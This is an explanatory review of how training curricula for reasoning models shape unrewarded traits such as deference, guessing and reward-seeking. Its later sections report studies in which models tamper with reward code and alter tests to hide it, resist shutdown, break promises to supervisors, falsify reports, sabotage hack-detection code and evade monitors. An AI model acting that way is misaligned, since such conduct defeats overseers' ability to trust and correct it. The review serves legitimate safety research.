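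L is the length of the response, M is the maximum length in the group, and w rises from 0 to 1 as the problem becomes easier or harder. Hard problems also get 16 rollouts instead of 8, and the extra rollouts can include an earlier successful solution as a hint.

λ is only 0.0001, but the adjustment can still matter. In a group of correct answers to an easy problem, the rewards differ only by length, and dividing by their standard deviation turns those tiny differences into full-sized advantages. In a group of wrong answers to a hard problem, the same arithmetic gives the strongest reinforcement to the longest one.

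The table shows average response lengths in tokens for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The entropy filter selects problems by how uncertain the model is about its own words and doesn't reward length.

| Difficulty level | Random selection | Entropy filter | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 357 | 326 | 356 |
| 2 | 442 | 452 | 428 |
| 3 | 539 | 574 | 518 |
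| 4 | 726 | 682 | 689 |
| 5 (hardest) | 812 | 913 | 912 |

DARE lengthened responses to the hardest problems by 12% and slightly shortened responses to most other problems, while accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.6%. The paper reports that average length fell from 627 to 601 tokens. But weighting its figures by the number of problems at each level gives about 637 tokens, so responses may have become slightly longer overall.

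Zhou and colleagues say that filtering alone cannot make effort depend on difficulty, because it changes which problems the model sees but not how much reasoning each level receives. Across the six filters they tested, average length stayed within 4% of the average under random selection. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* also found similar lengths across curricula. However, the entropy filter produced a contrast between the easiest and hardest problems that was about as large as DARE's, or larger. This could be chance, since there is only one result per filter, but it fits poorly with the claim that filtering can't have such an effect.

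Other experiments suggest that task selection can change response length considerably. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* trained a model with PPO on four problems the model always failed, and the model's responses grew longer. With the usual settings, PPO, like GRPO, penalises each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. Correct answers receive more reward per token when they are short, and a second phase of training on problems the model sometimes solved made its responses shorter.

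In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) kept extra moderately easy problems in the training data for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, without an explicit length penalty. Average output length across six tests fell from 11,491 to 6,270 tokens. It fell by 58% on a set of very hard olympiad problems but rose by 19% on grade-school problems. The effect depended on difficulty, but in the opposite direction to the one DARE aims for.

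The easy problems may not be the only reason responses became shorter. Training capped responses at about 16,000 tokens, and at first more than 15% of them reached the cap and usually earned no reward. The cap therefore acted as a length penalty on hard problems. Bounhar and colleagues compared the trained model with the model before training, not with a run that had the same cap and fewer easy problems.

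These results show that the claim about filtering is too strong, but not that a filter can reliably produce a chosen pattern of effort. Even direct rewards for length can have unintended effects. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the effects of such rewards did not follow the usual assumption that harder questions need more tokens.

Shorter responses save users time and money if accuracy holds. In Bounhar and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a 30-problem contest fell from 73% to 60% after the first stage, then rose to 70% after a second stage on harder problems.

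### Guessing and giving up

Lucky guesses, like hacks, compete with sound reasoning for reinforcement. If a model solves a hard problem by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and guesses the answer correctly in another 3%, three quarters of the reinforcement for successes goes to guessing.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports examples of this problem. In one, the model answered a geometry question with only "40", which was correct and earned the full reward. Training only on problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts gave an average score of 30.9% on five tests, compared with 36.7% for training on the full dataset. When the researchers trained separate copies of the model on single problems, some of the hard problems helped, but many sharply reduced accuracy, sometimes to below its starting level.

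Nguyen and colleagues found benefits from hard problems, but under different conditions. They had removed problems that remained unsolved after training, and they measured success over 128 attempts, where an occasional bad guess has little effect.

The same paper looked for changes inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. Easy problems strengthened features linked to direct calculation and short answers. Medium problems strengthened features linked to checking and drawing conclusions, while hard problems often strengthened features linked to filler words and notation. The feature labels are partly subjective, but they are consistent with the drop in accuracy.

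Hard problems were more useful for training when the researchers reversed them, giving the model the answer and asking it to recover a number from the question. The model then scored 26.5% on MinervaMath, compared with 15.8% after training on the original versions.

Selecting problems of medium difficulty should reduce lucky guessing on open-ended problems, but not on multiple-choice ones. Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so a filter that keeps problems with success rates between 20% and 80% would not exclude questions the model only guesses at. Bounhar and colleagues removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from their second stage, which avoids this problem.

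Impossible tasks can have a different effect. When *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* used GRPO on problems the model never solved, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model affected the updates. The shortest responses then became much shorter, which would look to a user like the model giving up.

Of these changes, confident guessing is the most likely to harm users. A bare answer gives them no reasoning to check, and a benchmark that grades only final answers counts a lucky guess as skill. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also encourages guessing, because a guess sometimes earns 1 while admitting ignorance always earns 0. This incentive exists under any curriculum, but one that favours problems beyond the model's ability gives the model more opportunities to guess.

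## How traits that nobody rewards spread through training

Guessing becomes more common because guesses sometimes earn the reward. A trait can also spread without being rewarded, if it happens to accompany one that is. In 1959, for example, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations many also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues call the equivalent in language models "trait hitchhiking". They describe it with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to show how natural selection changes the average traits of a population.

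### The Price equation

For a language model, the population is every output it could give to a set of test prompts. Let s be an output's trait score, for example 1 if the output defers to the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s, weighted by each output's probability.

A training step multiplies each output's probability by a factor ω, which is above 1 if the output becomes more likely and below 1 if it becomes less likely. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1.

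The step might also change an output's score, from s to s + Δs. The new trait level is then the old-probability average of ω(s + Δs), so the change is

ΔT = average(ωs) - average(s) + average(ωΔs).

Because ω averages 1, the first two terms together are the covariance of ω and s, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This gives the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average(ωΔs).

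The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more likely. Suppose 30% of a model's answers defer to the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.1 times as likely on average. Their share rises to 33%, and the covariance is 0.33 - 0.30 = 0.03. The calculation is the same whether the reward was for deference or for something that occurred alongside it.

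The last term, transmission, is the change in the same output's trait score during training. It is zero for traits that can be read from the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the model, because training may change the internal activity that accompanies the same text.

The equation follows from definitions, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test whether a limited sample of outputs is enough to estimate its terms and whether unrewarded traits change during training.

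Soubki and colleagues began with a simulation that used a table of 512 prompts, with 16 possible responses each, instead of a language model. Each response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. It could also have a trait that did not affect reward but was more or less common among high-quality responses. GRPO made the trait more frequent when it was associated with high quality and less frequent when it was associated with low quality. If no response had the trait at the start, it could not spread.

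### Training with hints

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. It answered four-option arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt also included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control group trained without suggestions. All conditions used the same arithmetic questions, and the researchers ran each condition three times. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question.

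The test for deference used 512 other questions, each in two versions with hints suggesting different wrong answers. A model's score is how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that same answer when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic or always picks B, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

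Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The covariances, summed over all 100 updates, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

The reward and the arithmetic were the same throughout, so the hints caused the difference. Unlike the foxes' floppy ears, though, deference itself helped earn reward. A model that can't do the sum gets more reward by copying a hint that is right 75% of the time than by guessing among four options. Copying was therefore useful in training but became harmful when the hints were always wrong. This makes the hint experiment a less clean example of hitchhiking than the simulation, though a more realistic one.

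The test prompts worded the hints differently from the training prompts, so the models had learned more than a response to particular phrases. But they were still answering the same kind of arithmetic question. The experiment shows a change in a trait, though it doesn't show whether the models would also defer to a user on other subjects, such as medicine.

### Changes inside the model

A second experiment followed traits that can't be read from the text. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's grade-school word problems for 20 updates. They tracked 15 features using a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into features. Before training, five were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither.

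The researchers trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features. Any given text therefore produced the same feature activity throughout training, which made the transmission term zero. Across the ten features associated with right or wrong answers, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. The predictions were also about the right size, with a slope of 1.02.

Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, while the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% at the start to 63% at the end. Traits and skill can therefore change on different timescales, and a comparison of models at equal skill might miss a trait that changed early.

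The 0.98 is evidence that the sampling method works, but not that the changes matter to users, because the researchers didn't identify what any of the features represented.

Training all the layers made transmission important for some features. For features associated with correct answers, transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change, compared with 2% for features associated with wrong answers. In all three runs, one feature became less active over the first three updates because transmission pushed it down more than selection pushed it up. Anyone who looked only at the total change would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

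### Where a curriculum enters

Soubki and colleagues changed the hints but not the rule for choosing tasks. The curriculum effect described here is inferred from their equation, and the rates are invented.

Suppose a model copies the user's hint in a fraction f of its attempts and works out its own answer in the rest. Hints are right with probability q, and the model's own answers with probability a. The pass rate is then

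p = fq + (1-f)a.

Suppose also that each update changes an output's probability in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below average. The selection term is then proportional to the covariance of copying with reward. Attempts that copy the hint and pass make up fq of the total, so this covariance is

fq - fp = f(1-f)(q-a).

Deference grows on tasks where the hints are more reliable than the model and shrinks where they are less reliable. This would explain the result of the hint experiment if the small model's own accuracy was between 25% and 50%. That is plausible, since guessing alone would score 25% and the model had at most 16 tokens for each response.

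Now suppose that f is 0.3, q is 0.75 and the pool contains equal numbers of easy and harder tasks.

| Tasks | Model's own accuracy | Pass rate | Covariance of copying with reward | In 20% to 80% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 89% | -0.042 | No |
| Harder | 50% | 58% | +0.053 | Yes |

Under uniform sampling, the two kinds of task nearly cancel out, and the average covariance is +0.005. A difficulty band from 20% to 80% keeps only the harder tasks, where deference increases reward, so the average rises to +0.053. The pressure towards deference is then about ten times as strong, even though the reward and the task pool haven't changed.

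The covariance can also be written as f(q-p), so training reinforces deference whenever the pass rate is lower than the accuracy of the hints. A curriculum that aims for a 50% pass rate therefore reinforces deference to hints that are right more than half the time and discourages deference to less accurate ones. With uniform sampling from a fixed pool, the reinforcement should fade as the model becomes more accurate than the hints. An adaptive curriculum can sustain it by replacing each mastered task with one where the hint is still more likely to be right than the model.

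This assumes that hints are equally reliable on easy and harder tasks, but real users' suggestions may not be. If hints were right only 40% of the time on the harder tasks, the covariance there would be -0.021, and training on either kind of task would discourage deference.

The result also depends on how the selector measures pass rates. The table assumes that each task gets a new hint every time the model sees it, so that the pass rate averages over right and wrong hints. A selector that measured difficulty without any hints would make the same choice, since it would see pass rates of 95% and 50%. But if every task keeps one fixed hint, the selector sees four kinds of task:

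| Tasks | Hint | Share of pool | Pass rate | Covariance | In 20% to 80% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | 37.5% | 97% | +0.011 | No |
| Easy | Wrong | 12.5% | 67% | -0.200 | Yes |
| Harder | Right | 37.5% | 65% | +0.105 | Yes |
| Harder | Wrong | 12.5% | 35% | -0.105 | Yes |

The band now keeps the easy tasks with wrong hints, which discourage deference more than any other tasks do. The average covariance inside the band is +0.002, less than half its value under uniform sampling. The same band can therefore multiply the pressure toward deference by ten or reduce it, depending on whether the hint stays with the task.

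That protection would disappear if deference became common. A model that copied hints in 80% of its attempts would pass the easy tasks with wrong hints only 19% of the time. That pass rate is below the band, so the curriculum would drop those tasks when they were most needed to discourage copying.

Most sets of maths problems contain no hints, but the algebra applies to any trait that an attempt either has or lacks. Then f is the share of attempts with the trait, q is their success rate, and a is the success rate of attempts without it.

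There is also a limit on how strong the selection can be. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which here is

√(f(1-f)) × √(p(1-p)).

For a trait found in 30% of attempts, the limit is 0.23 on a task with a 50% pass rate and 0.10 on one with a 5% pass rate. The tasks that give the strongest signal for skill therefore also allow unrewarded traits to change the most. In large groups, GRPO cancels the second factor by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the limit is the same at every pass rate between 0 and 100%. In either case, a trait unrelated to success never comes close to the limit.

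Researchers could test this directly by training some models with a difficulty band and others with uniform sampling, on the same questions and hints, and comparing their deference. The test would take little compute, since each run of the hint experiment used only 12,800 short responses.

### From covariance to cause

A covariance shows that a trait accompanied the outputs that training reinforced, but not why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper was written by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive and otherwise misaligned behaviour in AI models, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Developers who know which pressure is spreading a misaligned trait can try to remove that pressure instead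 of correcting the behaviour it produces. Apollo Research tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines, and argues that researchers could use measurements to settle disputes that now rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

The best-known of those arguments is the behavioural selection model. Its basic unit is the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences its actions (definition quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. The outcome also depends on which patterns were likely to be there in the first place, for instance because they are simple.

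A model might follow hints in training because it trusts users, or because it predicts that the checker will accept the suggested answer. As long as both reasons lead to the same answers, rewards can't favour one over the other, and which one prevails depends on the model's starting tendencies. They lead to different answers on a task where the user is plainly wrong, because a model that predicts what the checker will accept would ignore the hint. In this framework, a curriculum matters because it determines how often the model sees such tasks, and pass rates alone don't identify which tasks these are.

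The Price equation gives the exact change in a measured trait but does not identify its cause. The behavioural selection model describes possible causes, such as motivations, but researchers mostly have to infer these from behaviour. Apollo Research is trying to quantify the causes. Its framework may therefore be the most useful of the three for studying curricula, because a trainer needs to know whether a selection rule strengthens a particular pressure. The framework is very new, and other groups have not had time to test it.

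### A toy model of reward-seeking

Much of the interest in behavioural selection comes from concern about reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get the reward instead of only about the task. *Physics of RL* analyses how reward-seeking might spread, using a toy model with almost the same algebra as the hint example. In each training environment, a fraction of attempts are reward-seeking, and reward-seeking and ordinary attempts each have their own average reward. If the average is higher for reward-seeking attempts, training makes them more common.

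Both approaches also improve with practice. Puria (2026) writes in *Puria's Shortform* that highly rewarding a behaviour makes a model more skilled at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations. Both effects carry over to similar tasks.

In a single environment, reward-seeking that starts out rare may never become common, because ordinary skill can catch up before it spreads. But if a habit of thinking about reward transfers between environments more easily than ordinary skills do, each additional environment strengthens reward-seeking more than it strengthens any one skill. For example, learning to sort a list does little to help a model with chemistry, but learning to work out what the grader rewards could help with both.

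*Physics of RL* therefore suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant. The boundary between the cases where it does and doesn't become dominant is roughly a straight line when its initial frequency and the number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting model strongly affects which traits become dominant.

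An adaptive curriculum could make reward-seeking more or less likely. It removes tasks the model has mastered, so the model's ordinary skill stays low on the remaining tasks and reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer. But limiting training to a narrow range of difficulty may also leave fewer kinds of task, and in the toy model less diversity makes reward-seeking less likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

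The toy model also assumes that reward-seeking increases reward. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is just one of a family of motivations that training would reinforce as strongly as possible, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Evidence from real models is limited. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as the user, likes. They then check which of the two the model tries to please, and repeat the test on versions of the model from different stages of RLVR. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate their result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. One failed replication can't rule out reward-seeking in other models,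 but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce it.

### Tracking and penalising traits

The Price equation can explain a change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. Predicting later updates would also require a theory of how the covariance changes as the model learns. The formula with f, q and a can predict a direction only because it makes strong assumptions about how the model behaves.

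Soubki and colleagues therefore recommend measuring unwanted traits at checkpoints throughout training instead of only at the end. Estimating the selection term well requires checkpoints that are close together. At the start of the run in which all layers were trained, two checkpoints only three updates apart differed so much that 512 sampled responses carried only as much information as about 6 to 12. Measuring the trait level itself doesn't require closely spaced checkpoints, only fresh responses from each one.

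Trainers who use an adaptive curriculum could add a check that takes less work, since they already have the rollouts, rewards and pass rates. They could compare how common a trait is in successes and in failures at each level of difficulty. If deference were more common in successes than in failures, but only on tasks inside the difficulty band, that would be an early sign that the selection rule was making the model more deferential. This check would work only for traits the trainers had thought to measure.

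Once they find an unwanted trait, trainers could penalise it. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the reward

task reward - λ × trait score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hint example, the covariance becomes f(1-f)(q-a-λ). The easy tasks need no penalty, because they already discourage copying. The harder tasks need λ to be above 0.25, and tasks that the model can solve only 30% of the time would need it to be above 0.45. A penalty that works at the beginning could therefore become too weak as an adaptive curriculum moves on to harder tasks.

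Deference is also hard to score in a single response. If the hint is right, a model that copies it gives the same answer as one that does the sum, so a penalty for agreeing with the user would punish correct work. The experiment avoided this by comparing two versions of each question, which measures average deference over many responses but can't score each one.

Penalties can also teach a model to hide a trait from whatever detects it. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in reward hacking. When a monitor makes systematic mistakes, a model can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses, and removing the flagged rollouts from training doesn't prevent this.

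*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn from rollouts flagged by a monitor but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters, which the trainer deletes after training. Since the monitor doesn't affect the reward, the model gains nothing by evading it. Deleting the parameters reduced or stopped the reward hacking, including some that the monitor had missed, while most of the improvement on the intended tasks remained. The paper covers reinforcement learning on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

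Hu and colleagues caution that they used only small models and simple monitors. The method might also work for unrewarded traits that training reinforces along with rewarded behaviour, but a monitor would have to recognise at least some examples of the trait. That could be difficult for a trait such as deference, which may be spread thinly across thousands of otherwise good answers.

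## Whether early training tasks leave lasting dispositions

The Price equation describes training one update at a time. It can explain why deference spreads in the first hundred steps, but it can't show whether any of it remains after ten thousand more steps on different tasks. A curriculum determines which tasks come first, so its effect on a model's final dispositions depends partly on how long early dispositions last.

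### Arguments for persistence and for erasure

The boldest case for persistence comes from shard theory, a research programme about how past reinforcement shapes an agent's values. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the programme, starts from the observation that reinforcement strengthens whichever computations were active shortly before the reward. In its main example, a baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar strengthens the computation that made him reach for a bright red disc, and that computation then becomes active again whenever he sees one. The theory calls such computations shards and treats an agent's values as the collection of shards that reinforcement has built up.

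Early shards can last because a capable agent partly chooses its experiences, and therefore its reinforcement. Most people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding but avoid it because they don't want to become someone who cares mainly about heroin. Similarly, an agent's existing values could steer it away from experiences that would strengthen rival values.

A weaker version of the argument does not assume such foresight. Once early tasks have made one approach dominant, even a better one has few chances to be reinforced, as in strategy collapse. An adaptive curriculum adds another feedback loop, because the model's behaviour also influences which tasks it sees next.

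Shard theory is mostly untested. The overview says that the experiments have yet to be done and that the attempt is "probably not going to pan out". The theory also has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

*Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases* (2022) gives arguments for and against path dependence in training and stays mostly neutral. It calls training path-dependent if small changes to the process can significantly change how the final model generalises. This could happen if a feature learned early works well enough to leave little error for a competing feature to learn from. But a more efficient mechanism might form late in training and replace many earlier ones. If a broad set of tasks has one clearly best solution, training should also reach it from many different starting points.

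Readers' comments on the post give evidence on both sides. Language models of many sizes develop induction heads, circuits that continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. That suggests the details of training matter little, at least for this mechanism. But pre-training can "ossify" a network, so that it learns a later task less well than a fresh network would. One commenter argues that whether early tasks have lasting effects probably depends on the training process, and that seems right.

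The best argument that RLVR erases bad habits from early training is that a broad mix of later tasks will probably include some on which a bad habit lowers reward. Training on those tasks should weaken the habit, however it began. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the later mix contains enough of these tasks.

### When order makes a difference

In the simple model behind the hint example, order makes no difference at all. Each small update changes the log odds of a habit by about

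r × (q - a),

where r is the learning rate and, as before, q and a are the success rates with and without the habit. If those success rates stay fixed for each task, the changes simply add up.

Suppose a model shows a habit in 10% of its attempts. One block of tasks raises the log odds of the habit by 4, and another lowers them by 4. The model ends at 10% in either order, but halfway through training the rate is 86% if the block that raises the odds comes first and 0.2% if the other does.

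Task order can therefore have a lasting effect only through something this theoretical model leaves out. Practice on early tasks could change the success rates on later ones. A habit could also become so rare that the model being trained never produces it, so later training cannot reinforce it. Or the curriculum could select tasks adaptively, which makes later tasks depend on the habits already formed.

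This could happen in the version of the hint example where each task keeps the same hint. If the difficulty band runs from 20% to 80%, a model that copies hints in 70% of its attempts trains only on easy tasks with wrong hints. This training reduces its copying to about 60%, where other tasks enter the band and roughly balance the downward pressure. A model that copies hints in 80% of its attempts has no tasks in the band, so its rate of copying stays the same.

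Uniform sampling would put almost the same slight pressure on both models. The rates are invented, and a trainer would soon notice an empty band, but the calculation shows that an adaptive rule can preserve a difference between models.

### Generalists, conditional policies and churn

So far, the early and later tasks have affected the same habit in the same way wherever it appears. In practice, companies alternate between different kinds of training, such as RLVR on code and supervised examples of helpful conversation, and a model may learn to tell them apart.

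One theoretical account predicts three possible outcomes. If a single way of behaving works well in every phase, training should produce a generalist, whose disposition lasts because each phase reinforces it. If the phases reward conflicting behaviour and are easy to tell apart, the model should learn a conditional policy, for example cheating on coding tasks while behaving well in conversation. If the phases conflict but look alike, the result should be churn, in which each phase partly overwrites what the model learned in the one before.

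How fast the training tasks change also matters. Small transformers trained on a changing set of regression problems either kept relearning the latest set or found a general method that worked for all of them. Slower changes made relearning more likely. By that logic, a curriculum that moves through long, separate stages is more likely to cause relearning than one that keeps returning to earlier tasks.

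A conditional policy would be the hardest outcome to detect, because a safety test that resembles ordinary conversation might not show how the model behaves on the tasks where it learned to cheat.

### Which goals do agents in mazes learn?

Brown and Young (2026) directly varied the order of training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that searched small mazes for a coloured shape such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on a single goal, then trained copies of each on one of eight goals in a second stage, which made 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

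The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage also lasted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

Order mattered most when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained to find a cross of one colour and then a cross of another came to value crosses more strongly, but valued the new colour much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the two stages could significantly change its final preferences. Brown and Young could predict preferences from training histories with a model that tracks only a few variables, so these effects seem to follow regular patterns.

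However, the training mazes for these 108 agents contained only one object, so an agent that still preferred its first goal lost no reward in the second stage. The result therefore shows only that a preference can outlast training that does not penalise it. The researchers also changed, between stages, what earned the reward, and they fixed the order in advance instead of adapting it to the agent.

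Adaptive selection can help an agent learn the right goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes and rewarded it for reaching cheese. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse could do well by running to the corner and ignoring the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that does this loses at most 1% of the available reward.

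The researchers prove that training for the highest average reward can produce this corner-seeking policy when the informative mazes are rare enough. A curriculum that prioritises high-regret mazes should instead find the informative ones, because a corner-seeking mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result in them. They also prove that a policy with nearly the lowest achievable worst-case regret must perform nearly optimally on any mix of the mazes.

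Their experiments used this task and two others. Informative mazes made up between 0.001% and 10% of the supply. With random sampling, the mouse needed about 10% informative mazes to learn the right goal in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer. The most advanced method, which also edited mazes and was given the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three tasks even at 0.001%.

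That method was given the best possible score for each maze, which trainers usually don't know. When the researchers instead estimated that score from the mouse's own past results, the maze-editing method did worse than random sampling in a task about collecting keys and opening chests. The mouse rarely scored well by chance in the informative mazes, so the method underestimated how much the mouse could improve there.

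Selecting by pass rate might also miss the informative mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner succeeds every time the cheese is there and almost never when it isn't, so both kinds of maze have a learnability score near zero. The informative mazes would score higher only if the mouse sometimes found the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether selecting for learnability prevents wrongly learned goals.

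The method also needs a reward that favours the right goal in the informative mazes. If a hack earns full reward, the measured regret is zero, so regret would not lead this kind of curriculum to select the task again.

### Language models that learn to cheat

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, published by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, is the best-known early test of training a language model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. At first the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, a situation it had not trained on.

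The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also altered tests in a way that would hide the change. A model that had not trained on the sequence never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Training the model to stop flattering users made tampering less common but did not eliminate it.

The last result is some evidence against complete erasure. But the tasks always ran from mild to severe, with no shuffled or reversed sequence for comparison, and their order did not adapt to the model. The experiment therefore shows that training on these tasks can lead to tampering, but not whether their order contributed.

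MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used more realistic tasks in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those hacks. When the model learned to hack, other kinds of misbehaviour increased sharply. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking.

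The researchers next applied ordinary conversation-based safety training. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but remained misaligned in some tests where it acted as an agent. This looks like the conditional policy described above, and it suggests that later training may correct a disposition only in situations similar enough to the later tasks. The researchers varied the content of training and the accompanying instructions, but they didn't compare different training orders or use adaptive selection.

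*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) also changed the content of training. It did not test whether the same hackable environments would have done less harm if they had come earlier or later in training, or had been mixed with sound tasks.

Mixing in sound tasks may not stop a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate 1,073 examples of harmless cheating, such as filling a poem with the words the user had said they would count. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat at chess and sometimes resisted being shut down. The wider misbehaviour appeared even when ordinary examples heavily outnumbered the cheating ones.

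Taylor and colleagues did not find the effect when all the cheating examples involved code. Variety among the cheating tasks may therefore matter more than their share of training. If so, a curriculum that spreads training across many kinds of flawed task would be a concern. However, the study used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and varied only the content of the examples.

### Reward-seeking during a production run

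*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used the synthetic-document test described in the previous section to track how one disposition developed across four checkpoints from a single run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints had no safety training.

They made pairs of copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned from documents that graders prefer single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if each copy uses the style attributed to graders more often than the other copy does, the model is giving the grader's preference more weight than the user's. The researchers did the same for two other points of style and for conflicts involving OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

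The pull towards the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased between the early and late checkpoints. The balance between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python exercises and on a test involving a promise, but the evidence from two other tests was mixed.

The researchers also used the test with a promise to study honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then was given a task it could complete only with that tool. This time, one copy of each checkpoint learned that graders reward completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

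| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders reward completion | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

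The measure has some weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, the tests usually identified that party. But on three of the four tests, a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which they attribute to a bias in the original model and to imperfect training. They also checked whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that this didn't adequately explain the trend.

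Two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack scored higher on the same test. On one point of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression of how strongly each had learned to hack.

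The disposition grew over o3's training run, which fits steady accumulation better than a lasting effect from the first tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that many environments reward attention to the grader, and *Physics of RL* makes the same argument. But Højmark and colleagues studied only one run and didn't vary the order of tasks or how the trainers selected them. Later checkpoints had trained for longer and may also have seen a different mix of tasks, so the results can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of further training. The trend also may not be universal, since an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3 failed.

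Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a related trend in Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack, and this difference grew over training. When researchers steered that activity away from the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

### Counter-measures

Inoculation prompting is one way to limit the harm from hackable tasks. During training, the trainer adds an instruction that presents the hack as acceptable. A model that exploits the loophole is then following instructions, so learning the hack conflicts less with the rest of its training in good behaviour.

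MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one such line reduced final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of attempts. Trainers can therefore weaken the link between hacking and wider misbehaviour without changing the tasks or their order. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which the method still led to undesirable generalisation.

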